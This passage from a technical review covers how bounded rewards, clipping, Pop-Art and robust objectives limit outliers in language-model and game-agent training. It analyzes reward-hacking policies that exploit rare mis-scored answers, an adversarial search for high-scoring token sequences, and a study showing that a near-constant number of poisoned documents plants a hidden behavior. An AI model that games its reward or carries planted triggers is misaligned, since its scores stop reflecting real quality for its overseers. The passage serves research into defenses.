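A bounded reward blocks the construction because no output can score above the bound. If all rewards lie in an interval of width 1, no policy can raise the average reward by more than √(KL/2), which is 0.012 at the KL divergence in the table's bottom row. A large gain in reward therefore requires a large change in the policy, which the penalty can discourage. The bound doesn't correct errors within the range, so training still favors outputs mistakenly scored at the top, but the gain from them is limited.

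It also matters whether the bound is applied before or after averaging. Let σ be the sigmoid function, which never exceeds 1, and let E be the average over answers. Squashing each reward and then averaging gives E[σ(U)]. Averaging first gives σ(E[U]), which is also bounded but leaves the failure in place, because one rare answer can still push E[U] so high that σ(E[U]) is almost 1. No policy can do much better than that on reward, so the only substantial improvement left is to reduce the KL cost, and as that cost falls, V returns to its starting level. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all near-optimal policies for this objective have V close to the starting value.

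Suppose rewards under the starting policy are approximately standard normal and β is 0.1. An honest policy raises every reward by 2 and has a KL divergence of 2 from the starting policy. A hacking policy behaves like the starting policy, except that one in 100,000 of its answers gets a mistaken score of 1.5 million. Its KL divergence is 0.0003.

| Objective | Honest policy | Hacking policy |
|---|---|---|
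| Squash the average: σ(E[U]) − 0.1·KL | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average the squashed rewards: E[σ(U)] − 0.1·KL | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Limiting the KL divergence itself is less clearly effective. Some training programs continually adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, which limits how far V can rise. Kwa and colleagues think it likely that V would still end up near its starting value with heavy-tailed errors, because a policy with a fixed KL budget gains more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. They support this with an informal model but do not prove it.

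### Changing the penalty instead of the reward

Another option is to keep the rewards and replace the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly to rare answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(P‖Q) = log(Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

and it approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. With α = 2, the sum contains P(x)²/Q(x), which is huge for an answer that was almost impossible under Q. In the power-law example, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 at t = 100 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The best policy changes too. A KL penalty favors high scores exponentially, whereas the order-2 penalty gives each answer extra weight in proportion to how far its score exceeds some cutoff, and gives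 no weight to answers below the cutoff.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi divergence limits the gain in the average reward U whenever Pr(|U| ≥ t) is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. Values of θ below 1 cover many heavy-tailed distributions, but not power laws. The limit grows like the divergence to the power 1/θ, so it is looser for heavier tails. It rules out unlimited inflation of U but does not guarantee any improvement in V.

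Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising each score to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for V. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and leveled off. But all the runs used β = 1, and a policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than from its different shape.

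### Measurements of reward-model tails

Whether these results apply to real systems depends on how those systems' errors (X) are distributed. Researchers can't observe the errors directly, so they have measured the scores (U) instead. A light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed X but does not prove it.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The OpenAssistant scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

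They then used an optimization method designed to attack language models to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored only about two points higher than an ordinary answer, and Llama would almost never produce it. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 13, which is far less reward per unit of divergence than in any row of the table above.

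These results are reassuring about ordinary use of those two models but provide little evidence about the extreme tail. A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include anything with a probability much below 1 in 16,000, while the construction depends on answers many orders of magnitude rarer. The search reaches further into the tail, but Kwa and colleagues note that it covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

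Zhang and colleagues later described widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They also trained a policy to exploit a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by feeding it sequences of token numbers that need not form sensible text. With a KL penalty, the resulting scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a Rényi penalty of order 4 reduced the excess. Measurements on ordinary text can therefore miss heavier tails that appear under optimization. The result does not show that the theorem's condition holds, because a tail can be heavier than normal and still count as light. The theorem also concerns the starting policy's scores, whereas these came from a policy that was already exploiting the model.

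Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measured the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they use these terms differently from *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a tail heavy if many answers score close to 1. Their measurements therefore cannot confirm or refute the condition in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but they are evidence that one overall histogram can hide large differences between prompts.

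Hsu and colleagues use these estimates to decide how far to trust the highest-scoring of several candidate answers. They conclude that exponential weighting is better when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom select the few outstanding answers. When many answers score near the top, they recommend linear weighting, which limits the influence of errors in the top scores. Their method moves between the two for each prompt. They warn that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers, which is more than many training programs sample per prompt.

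### One extreme reward in a GRPO group

GRPO inherently limits any advantage in a group of G answers to at most √(G − 1), because the advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to at most G. If one advantage is a, the others sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Adding a² gives a total of at least a²·G/(G − 1). This total is at most G, so a² ≤ G − 1.

This limits the size of the update, but an error can still change which answers the update favors. For example, four answers with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an error turns the 3 into 103, the advantages become −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. The last value is already at the limit of √3. The third answer was better than average, but training now discourages it nearly as much as the worst one.

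Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. When an error adds a large Δ to one reward, the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to Δ, while the difference between any two unaffected rewards stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that as a positive error grows, the advantage of every other answer approaches the same value, −1/√(G − 1).

A robust center such as the median removes only the shift in the baseline, and Li and colleagues prove that no choice of scale can correct the remaining distortion. Suppose the center stays fixed as the error grows, and each advantage is an answer's distance from the center divided by a common scale. The faulty answer's distance is still in the calculation. If the scale stays bounded, that answer's advantage grows without limit. If the scale grows fast enough to prevent this, the differences among the other answers' advantages shrink to zero.

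Their bounded map, u/√(1 + (u/κ)²), avoids this by limiting each distance u before the program computes the scale. The table shows the results of several methods on the four answers. The last three rows use the median as the center, and the last row uses κ = 2.

| Method | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 or 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, correct reward of 3 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
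| Ordinary GRPO, faulty reward of 103 | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 1.73 |
| Median center, root-mean-square scale | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Median center, median-distance scale | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 101.50 |
| Median center, bounded distances | −0.99 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 1.65 |

The bounded map restores the signs and most of the contrast, but training still reinforces the answer with the faulty reward more than any other. If that answer is bad, training still pushes the model in the wrong direction, though by a limited amount.

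Li and colleagues tested the effect on 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers. They shifted one reward in each group by 16 times the overall standard deviation, an extreme change that is more than a hundred times the typical spread within a group. Ordinary normalization kept 3.6% of the original contrast among the other answers, a robust center alone kept 3.5%, and the bounded map kept 52%. With a shift a quarter as large, ordinary normalization kept 14.5% and the bounded map kept 52.9%. They trained no model in this test, so it measures only the effect of the arithmetic. Their training runs with the complete method also showed gains in average accuracy.

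The map changes a distance u by at most |u|³/(2κ²), so a large κ leaves moderate rewards almost unchanged, but it also gives outliers more weight. If a program checks the answers and its rewards have a known range, κ can be set above that range with little distortion. With an open-ended reward model, there is no such range to guide the choice of κ.

### A bound on the combined training signal

Some training methods also give the tokens within an answer different weights, which could undo a limit on the answer's advantage. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) limit the advantage and the token weights jointly in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*.

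Their method first replaces each reward with its rank in the group, and then converts the rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. With N answers, the result cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2N)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The method then clips the raw token weights to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and rescales them to average 1. The combined signal for any token is therefore at most

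Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2N)) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

For their settings of N = 8 and ε = 0.2, the new bound is 1.53 × 1.5, or about 2.3. Ordinary normalization allows up to √7, or about 2.65, before any token weighting. The new bound holds for any reward and any answer length, but it does not cover the whole update, which also depends on how much the policy has changed since it generated the answer and on the gradient for each token.

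With ranks, the four answers above get advantages of −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15 whether the last reward is 3 or 103. But rewards of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give the same advantages, so the method treats a trivial difference like a large one. An error can still do harm by changing the order. If the first answer's reward becomes 103 instead, every other answer drops one rank, and the answer with a reward of 2 goes from 0.32 to −0.32.

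A rank-based limit also weakens the response to rare successes. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and only one answer in eight is correct. Ordinary normalization gives this answer the maximum advantage of 2.65, while ranks give it 1.53. All the rewards here are accurate, and training should reinforce the rare correct answer. Chen and colleagues report that their full method had the best scores on three of five visual reasoning benchmarks but did worse than the model before training on the other two. They suggest that rare successes may be part of the reason.

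### What squashing costs

Squashing a reward never reverses the order of two individual answers, because the function never decreases, although hard clipping can make them tie. But squashing can make training distinguish less strongly between answers and distort how it compares average rewards.

Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, a better score barely increases the reward. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the squashed reward by 0.23, while moving from 5 to 10 raises it by only 0.007. The gradient that would favor the better answer shrinks too. GRPO partly compensates when all the answers in a group are in the flat region, because it divides by their small standard deviation. After squashing, scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 become advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The answers keep their order and the advantages keep their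 overall scale, but most of the contrast is now between the lowest answer and the rest.

Clipping extreme rewards can reverse which of two policies has the higher average. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 200 once in a hundred attempts and otherwise nothing. The second averages 2, but clipping rewards at 10 lowers its average to 0.1, so training selects for the first. This is the right outcome only if the 200 is a scoring error rather than a real breakthrough.

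Clipping can also hide real losses. Kwa and colleagues use the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits are the true goal and are heavy-tailed. Suppose a strategy has a 0.1% chance each day of losing 10,000 and otherwise earns 1. On average, it loses about 9 per day. If the designer clips rewards to between −10 and 10, the average reward becomes 0.99, and training favors a strategy that will eventually ruin its owner.

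## Experiments on gradient clipping and suspicious training examples

In the simplest form of training, each step changes the parameters by the learning rate η times the batch's gradient, so clipping the gradient at length c limits the step to ηc. Without a limit, one batch of garbled text can move the parameters so far that the model does badly on everything, and the next gradients may be large as well. The training loss then jumps suddenly, which is called a loss spike. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so clipping limits the steps less directly.

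Spikes still happen in training runs that use gradient clipping. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a 375-billion-parameter language model, in which clipping gradients to a length of 1 took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. The gradient's length gave a clear warning of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when each standard deviation of increase multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.8 to 1.9.

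Developers also skip suspicious data. Google's PaLM model had about 20 spikes during training. After each one, engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and left out the batch that had triggered it (*COPUS*, 2026). The *OPEN-1B* run automatically skipped five steps whenever the unclipped gradient was longer than 5. Only two batches in the run triggered this rule, with gradient lengths of 5.78 and 6.88.

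A batch that triggers a spike may not be its main cause, however. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, reproduced spikes in small language models by using high learning rates, with gradient clipping at 1 throughout. Skipping the triggering batches only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well. The researchers also studied a slower failure that ruins a run after long, apparently healthy training. They traced it to rounding errors in the model's output layer, which filtering the data would not have fixed. Computing that layer at higher precision prevented the failure.

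### Clipping a batch or clipping each example

Suppose 63 of the 64 examples in a batch have the gradient (1, 0) and the last has (0, 6400). Their average is about (0.98, 100). Clipping this average to length 1 gives (0.01, 1.00), so the step has a normal length but goes almost entirely in the direction of the outlier. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging gives (0.98, 0.02), and the outlier has the same weight as any other example.

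Clipping limits a single example's share of the update only when the program clips each example's gradient separately. With a clipping threshold of c, replacing one of n examples then moves the average gradient by at most 2c/n. If the program clips the batch average instead, the same replacement can move it by up to 2c, which is enough to reverse the step completely.

Nobile and Grohs (2026) compared the two methods in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*. They first trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

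| Method | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.0% | 119 minutes |
| Clipping the batch average | 58.8% | 122 minutes |
| Clipping each example | 64.6% | 162 minutes |

Per-example clipping was still well ahead when stopped after 119 minutes. Batch clipping made little difference because it affected only 0.13% of steps. Gradients of different examples partly cancel in the average, so a batch can look normal even when some of its examples have very large gradients. Lowering the batch clipping threshold did not help either.

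Nobile and Grohs suggest that per-example clipping works by controlling a few outliers. But it clipped about 11 of every 64 examples, or 17%, far more than one would expect if it affected only rare errors. They did not report what the clipped pictures were or how accuracy changed in each category, so accuracy on unusual pictures could have fallen even though average accuracy rose.

They also trained a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, for which clipping every example's gradient was too slow to be worthwhile. The program already processed each batch of 512 text sequences in 64 groups of eight, so they clipped each group's gradient before combining the groups. An outlier can still dominate its own group, but that group supplies only one of 64 terms in the update. At each of three learning rates, this lowered the final loss by 0.006 to 0.009 compared with clipping once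 per batch. That improvement was small compared with the 0.057 reduction from raising the learning rate from its lowest to its highest setting.

Clipping also introduces a bias. Suppose 99 examples have a gradient of −1 and one has a gradient of 99. The average is zero, so the parameters are already at their best values. Clipping each gradient at 10 changes the average to −0.89, and training moves the parameters away from those values. This is a mistake if the hundredth example is real. In *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026) prove that, for smooth convex problems, clipped training converges with high probability even when the gradient noise has infinite variance, provided the clipping level suits the length of the run. They also prove that some error from this bias is unavoidable with a fixed clipping level.

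### Stretches of corrupted data

Limiting each step offers less protection when bad batches arrive one after another. If each step can move the parameters by at most ηc, a hundred corrupted batches in a row can move them by up to 100ηc.

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with OPAL, a system in which a language-model agent supervises the training of another network. The agent writes one program that measures how training is going and another that updates the parameters, and it can rewrite both during the run. The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. During four separate stretches of training, they replaced the data with random images and labels without telling the agent.

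OPAL lost 50 and 66 percentage points of test accuracy in the first two stretches, about as much as ordinary optimizers did. Between stretches, the agent changed its defenses. It first reduced the effect of high losses, then switched to clipping, and finally wrote a gate that held back any batch whose loss was far above that of recent clean batches. Once the agent had tuned the gate, OPAL lost 12 points in the third stretch and none in the fourth. Optimizers with clipping, and another called Stable-SPAM, still lost 28 to 76 points in each of these two stretches.

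The gate worked because it rejected the corrupted batches completely, whereas clipping let the model keep learning from them in smaller steps. But a high loss shows only that the model performs poorly on a batch. The first batches in a new language, or pictures of a new kind of object, could also have a far higher loss than recent data. The experiment included no such batches, so it didn't measure how often the gate would block useful data. The corruption was also unusually easy to detect because it affected whole batches. One bad picture among a hundred good ones would barely raise the batch's average loss. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

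Two of their other runs show how an outlier in one part of a network can affect the rest. In one image-generation run, the agent traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to a single component. Ordinary clipping shrinks the whole gradient by one factor, so each spike in that component also reduced the updates to the rest of the network. The agent then gave each part of the network its own limit, based on that part's recent gradients. In another run, the agent wrote a guard that cut the learning rate whenever the gradient's length exceeded three times its average. It later found that one noisy layer had caused nearly all of the cuts, and made the guard ignore that layer.

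### Wrong labels

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that clipping does not in general help with mislabelled examples, even though a model that has learned the right answer will have a high loss on a wrong label.

A classifier that chooses between two labels is usually trained with the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gives to an example's recorded label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the model's score has size 1 − p, which measures how strongly the example moves the model toward its recorded label. This size never exceeds 1, even without clipping. If the recorded label is wrong, however, the size stays close to 1 even when the model confidently predicts the other label. Clipping lowers the maximum but does not make the example's influence shrink as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong.

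Menon and colleagues propose limiting the derivative of the loss with respect to p instead. For a chosen τ above 1, their loss is linear in p below p = 1/τ, and the push on the score there becomes τp(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as p does. The table compares the three versions, with a clipping limit of 0.5 and τ = 2.

| Probability of the recorded label | Ordinary loss | With clipping | Menon and colleagues' loss |
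|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

The clipped version behaves like Huber's score, while the alternative resembles Tukey's biweight and shares its drawback. A correctly labelled example of a rare kind may also start with a probability of 0.001, and the model would then learn almost nothing from it.

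Menon and colleagues prove that clipping can fail to protect linear models from random label errors. For any clipping level, there are examples that a straight line separates perfectly, but label errors make the best classifier under the clipped loss no better than guessing. They note that this is a worst case, and that results are unlikely to be this bad with real data and nonlinear networks. The proof covers training on one example at a time, because clipping a whole batch is not equivalent to any simple change in the loss.

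Their experiments with deep networks give a better idea of typical behavior. They gave wrong labels to a random subset of the CIFAR-10 training images and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Chance of corrupting each label | Ordinary loss | With clipping | Menon and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
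| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

Clipping helped only at the highest error rate, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than the ordinary loss at every error rate. Even with clean labels, it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8%. Part of this drop may come from the strict threshold of 0.1, a tenth of the usual value for language models, so the results are not evidence that ordinary clipping reduces accuracy this much.

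Later work has tried limiting other quantities. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the length of the vector of scores a model produces, and reports that this works better than gradient clipping and combines well with it. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) builds on clipping with respect to the predicted probabilities.

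Training can also resist wrong labels without limiting the influence of individual examples. Bai and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels, and a model trained the ordinary way eventually memorized all of them. OPAL's agent used higher learning rates and averaged the parameters from many points in the run. Its model repeated only 4% of the wrong labels and gave the true label for 78% of those pictures.

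Another approach is to estimate directly which examples do harm. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* applies this approach to the human comparisons that train reward models. The method approximates how removing each comparison would change the model's performance on a validation set. Removing the 10% of comparisons that looked most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%. This method can keep a surprising but useful example, as long as the validation set contains cases that the example helps with.

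### Favoring rare groups when the data contain outliers

Some versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) emphasize high losses to help groups that a model serves badly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that outliers can defeat this purpose. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, two DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

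To test whether outliers were responsible, the researchers trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. Both DRO methods then became accurate and stable. Next, the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels. Ordinary training did only slightly worse, but both DRO methods did much worse and became unstable again. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the removal because the researchers knew those labels were wrong, while the removed fifth of the data probably included some people whose cases were just hard to predict.

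Their remedy, DORO, ignores the very highest losses and concentrates on the next highest. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the loss on every example and sorts the losses from highest to lowest.
2. It sets aside the highest share ε as possible outliers.
3. It computes the DRO loss on the rest. In the version based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), this is the average of the highest share α of the remaining losses.
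4. It updates the model to reduce that loss.

With 100 examples, ε = 1% and α = 10%, the algorithm ignores the worst example and learns from roughly the next ten. It repeats the selection for every batch, so it can still learn later from an example it ignored before.

The table gives each method's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the model classifies by whether the person has blond hair. CivilComments contains online comments, which the model classifies by whether they are toxic. The last two rows use χ², a different measure of distance between distributions.

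| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on the corresponding DRO method in every case, although the χ² gain on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also reduced instability during training but did not eliminate it. On CelebA, the standard deviation of the worst group's accuracy across passes through the data was 21 points with CVaR, 17 with CVaR and DORO, and 9 with ordinary training. Helping the worst group also lowered overall accuracy, which on CelebA was 95.0% with ordinary training and 82.2% with χ²-DRO and DORO.

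The choice of ε matters because a value large enough to remove outliers may also remove rare groups. As Zhai and colleagues increased ε on CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at ε = 0.5%, which they suspect is close to the dataset's real error rate. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so the 1% setting in their stability tests could have discarded the whole group if its losses had been the highest. Good results at that setting suggest that this did not happen, but the algorithm does nothing to prevent it.

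The method also needs group labels, though not for training. The researchers used group labels in the validation data to pick the best model from each run. They tried several ways to choose a model without those labels and found none satisfactory.

### Unequal costs in private training

Private training provides the most direct evidence of how per-example clipping harms rare groups. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), clips each example's gradient to a maximum length S, sums the results, and adds random noise in proportion to S. Clipping limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, and the noise hides the remaining influence.

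Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, lowers accuracy most for groups with few examples. In one experiment, they trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without clipping or noise, the network recognized 97% of 8s. Accuracy was 93% with clipping alone, 93% with noise alone, and 77% with both. For the digit 2, which kept all its examples, private training lowered accuracy only from 99% to 98%.

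The combination does so much damage because a random batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, compared with about 28 examples of a common digit. Without clipping, a rare class can make up for its small numbers with long gradients, because the network still gets many of its examples wrong. With S = 1, the gradients of two or three 8s add up to a length of at most 2 or 3, which is much smaller than the noise. In the private run, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 passes through the data, which clipping reduces by more than 99%. Training for longer did not close the gap.

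Accuracy also fell more for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier and for tweets in African-American English in a sentiment classifier. But the number of examples was not the only factor. In a classifier of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare in the training data.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a larger gap, with accuracy falling 7 points for well-represented classes and 68 points for an under-represented one, but also finds that the smaller group does not always lose the most. The loss depends on the length of a group's gradients as well as the size of the group. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports this with a theoretical analysis in which training clips the gradients of groups with larger gradients more severely and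 learns those groups' features less well.

*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) attributes most of the harm to clipping changing the direction of the update. Clipping shortens some gradients and leaves others alone, so their average points in a different direction. The paper proposes scaling all the gradients by the same factor, which preserves the direction.

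Lowering the clipping threshold S shortens long gradients more, but it also reduces the noise, which is proportional to S. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) finds that a lower threshold can allow stronger privacy before the accuracy gap between groups starts to widen. Starting from a good pretrained model may help more. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that large classifiers pretrained on public images and then privately trained on sensitive ones had gaps similar to those of equally accurate non-private models.

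A 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the unequal effects of private training across groups came mostly from reusing settings chosen for non-private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on tables of personal data and on images, with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Choosing settings specifically for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the gap between groups. The method that scales all gradients equally was also sensitive to these settings. A gap in one measure of performance did not always come with a gap in another, which may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

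These results apply only partly to ordinary training. Clipping without noise lowered accuracy on the rare digit by 4 points rather than 20, and a limit of 1 on each example's gradient is much stricter than the limit of 45 that Nobile and Grohs used on images.

### Influence without extreme values

All of these methods look for examples with unusually high losses or large gradients, but a small set of examples can also change a model by repeating a consistent pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data that included documents designed to teach a hidden behavior. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training data from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed to teach the behavior stayed nearly constant, so the share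 of the training data needed fell about 43-fold between the smallest and largest datasets. They found the same result in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a task.

This differs from the contamination results for averages, where a smaller share of bad data can do less damage. A network can learn to respond to one unusual cue without changing its behavior elsewhere, so a share too small to shift any average may still teach that response. Clipping each example's gradient would limit the effect of each planted document, but these effects can still add up if they all push in the same direction. A defense that discounts any small, consistent group of documents would also discount real information that appears in only a few places.

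## Experiments on limiting rewards in game-playing agents

Much of the experimental work on limiting rewards uses video games, where an agent learns by trial and error and its reward is the change in the score. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven Atari games with the same settings for all of them. For each possible action, DQN predicts the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward r, training moves the prediction for that action toward the target

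r + γ · (the highest predicted total from the next screen)

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Atari games score on very different scales, so a learning rate that suits rewards of 1 produces far too large an update when rewards are 1,000. DeepMind therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. In a 2015 version, it clipped rewards to the range −1 to 1. Atari scores change by whole numbers, so the effect is the same.

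The developers warned that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns between 100 and 1,600. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives 10 points for a pellet. Clipping turns all of these rewards into 1, so the agent in effect maximizes how often it scores rather than how many points it earns, and it prefers two pellets to a 1,600-point ghost.

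Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, give the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipped rewards make knocking down one pin as good as knocking down all ten. Clipping can also hide information about the game itself. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations, which the agent cannot tell apart using only the clipped reward.

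### Rescaling with Pop-Art

To avoid clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art, which adjusts the scale of the targets during training. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ instead of the target Y. Each new target updates these statistics:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY,  ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²,  σ² = ν − μ²

where β sets how quickly they change. The actual prediction is σ times the network's output, plus μ, so a change in μ or σ would alter the predictions for every situation. Pop-Art prevents this by correcting the weights w and bias b of the output layer:

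w_new = (σ/σ_new) · w,  b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

For example, an output of 0.5 stands for a prediction of 5 when μ = 0 and σ = 10. If a large target changes μ to 20 and σ to 100, the correction changes the output to −0.15, which still stands for a prediction of 5 because 100 × (−0.15) + 20 = 5.

A rescaled target can be at most √((1 − β)/β) from zero, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. With β = 1/G, this equals √(G − 1), the limit on an advantage in a GRPO group. In both cases, an extreme value also shrinks the differences among the others. If earlier targets were close to zero, a single target of 1,000,000 raises σ to about 10,000. Two ordinary targets that are 10 points apart then differ by only 0.001 after rescaling, and σ takes about 14,000 updates to fall by half.

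One test of Pop-Art imitated a rare event. A small network learned to output the value of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. With ordinary training, the network needed a low learning rate to withstand the large number, and it barely improved between appearances of that number. Rescaling without the output correction allowed faster learning, but errors on small numbers rose after each large one. Pop-Art did much better than either method. The label 65,535 was always correct, so the test shows how training copes with a real extreme value but doesn't show whether it resists a false one.

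The researchers then trained agents on 57 Atari games and measured the median length of the gradient in each game. Without reward clipping, the medians for the middle 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping the rewards reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two, with medians between about 1 and 20.

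The effect on scores was mixed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median difference was only 0.4 points in Pop-Art's favor, while the mean difference was 34 points. Some games changed dramatically:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
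| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so rewards more than about a dozen seconds away had little effect on them. Clipping helped in Time Pilot because frequent rewards happened to be a better short-term goal than large ones.

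### Compressing large values

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and compressed the predicted totals with the function

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

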